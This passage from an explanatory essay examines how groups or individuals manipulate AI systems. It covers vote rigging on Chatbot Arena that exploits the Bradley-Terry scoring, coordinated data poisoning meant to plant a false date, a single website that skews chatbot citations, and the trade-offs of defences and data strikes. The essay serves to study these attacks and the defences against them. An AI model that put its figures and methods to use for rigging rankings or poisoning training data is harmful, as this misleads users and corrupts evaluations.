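| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The last column matters more for defence. With a limit of 20 questions a day, one account would need about six years to ask 45,000 questions, while 50 accounts would need 45 days. Chatbot Arena already had rate limits and bot protection, and it was adding logins and more tests to check that users were human. Its operators knew of no real attempt to rig the rankings.

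Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a much cheaper method. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = e^a/(e^a + e^b)

and a and b are the two models' scores. If C beats B, B's score falls, and A may overtake B without having taken part. A particular model appears in only about 1% of matches, but an attacker can use this connection to profit from nearly all of them. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank. In one run with about 27,000 new votes, a small model called Phi-3 rose 15 places with rigging and one place without.

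The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. It found that many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. Some rose by as many as 20 places with up to 10,000. Models just below the top were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

Rankings can also be fragile without any cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank highest. Choosing those votes takes hindsight, so the result measures how close the contest is more than how easily someone could rig it.

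None of these numbers can be used to estimate what it would take to plant a false date. Two neighbours on a leaderboard can swap places after a tiny change in score, whereas a false date has to become more likely than the answer the model would otherwise give. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) points out that developers also use Bradley-Terry models to train reward models, so preference tuning may still share some of the weakness.

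### What a group adds to one person with a program

One person can now produce thousands of posts automatically, so a group no longer has a clear advantage in volume, or in consistency, since a program follows its instructions exactly and people often don't. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) simulated members who used the wrong symbol or put it in the wrong place in their résumés. In some cases, these mistakes cut the group's success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40% error rate.

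Recruiting people is also difficult. In a simple model that Hardt and colleagues borrowed from economics, joining a group costs c, and outsiders enjoy a fraction γ of its success without joining. A self-interested person joins only if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If joining has a cost of 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining makes sense once the group succeeds more than 20% of the time. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, joining never makes sense. Someone who wants chatbots to say 1913 benefits just as much when other people do the posting, so γ, the share of the benefit that outsiders get, is close to 1. The members of r/poisonai presumably post because they enjoy it, which the calculation doesn't include.

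Real people do add apparent independence. Fifty accounts with years of ordinary posts look like fifty separate people, while new fake accounts may not. Members of the group may also already belong to forums that vet newcomers, which a program would take months to get into. A group is also harder to ban. If one account makes 500 posts, a moderator can remove them all at once, but if 50 people make ten each and the moderator spots ten of those people, 400 posts remain. However, any member can reveal the plan, and recruiting in public reveals it from the start.

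A single person may be able to influence retrieval without appearing to be a crowd. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, a website about the American elections that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but linked to the site frequently in a second round of tests. These figures suggest that one well-placed site can achieve more than hundreds of scattered comments, but they count citations, not false answers, and don't measure effects on training.

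### Defences that silence honest minorities

A rule that discards unusual input will also discard input from honest people who disagree with the majority. Suppose a misprint in a guidebook has convinced 950 raters that the bridge opened in 1913, and 50 residents who have read the plaque mark that answer as wrong. In the data, the residents look the same as the 50 colluders, since both are small, unanimous groups with an unusual opinion. The residents may even have organised through a local history society. Taking the median would discard their view, and a filter that tracks how often people disagree with others might also exclude them from later rounds. The same could happen to patients with a rare disease when most raters know less about it than they do.

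Karan and colleagues, in their study of two groups, object to the usual terms "attackers" and "defenders" for a related reason. These terms imply that the system is good for everyone and worth defending. The researchers don't claim that all collective action is beneficial, and they accept that some people could misuse their findings.

Residents who want to correct an error also have a harder task than people who invent a new claim. Battiloro and colleagues explain that a group planting a signal can choose one that hardly anyone uses, but a group trying to erase an association has to overcome all the existing data that supports it. A strict filter adds to that disadvantage.

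Developers can reduce the problem by judging accounts instead of opinions. Fifty accounts opened from one address within an hour are suspicious whatever they say about the bridge. Most residents would pass such a check, though members of the society who all signed up after a meeting might not. Stricter identity checks would also put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Developers can also set a disputed answer aside and look for evidence, such as a photograph of the plaque. That takes staff time, and it works better for dates than for opinions.

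Leaving ratings unprotected can also silence minorities. If the only honest raters are 20 residents, 50 colluders will outvote them. Small communities are the most exposed because few outsiders rate answers about them. The objection that protecting ratings silences minorities is therefore strong against rules that penalise disagreement but rather weak against limits on fake accounts.

### Strikes and open protest

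Some groups try to influence a company without telling a model anything false. In a data strike, people stop supplying data, for instance by opting out of training or leaving a service. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) lists data strikes, data poisoning and "conscious data contribution" as ways for users to gain power over technology companies. In conscious data contribution, people deliberately give their data to an organisation they prefer. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) says the theory of collective action grew partly out of this research. Hardt and colleagues give the everyday example of social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the site's algorithm won't promote them.

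A strike usually needs far more people than a deception. If 50 of 1,000 raters with typical views stop rating, the average barely changes because the others give similar ratings. Strikers have much power only when the company can't replace what they supply, as when they run the only forum that discusses the Tarnwick bridge. Even then, the strike could help a liar. If half of the 100 true passages about the bridge disappear, 51 false ones are enough to outnumber the 50 that remain.

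A group can also label its data openly, with a notice on each page that the authors object to AI training or that the contents are satire. A developer who respects the notice can leave the page out, and nobody is misled. The résumé writers who added a symbol without changing their labels are harder to classify, since every line of their résumés remained true but they still meant to fool the model. The members of r/poisonai are clearly deceptive. Their community's name reveals the plan, but a copy of one post in a training corpus may not include it.
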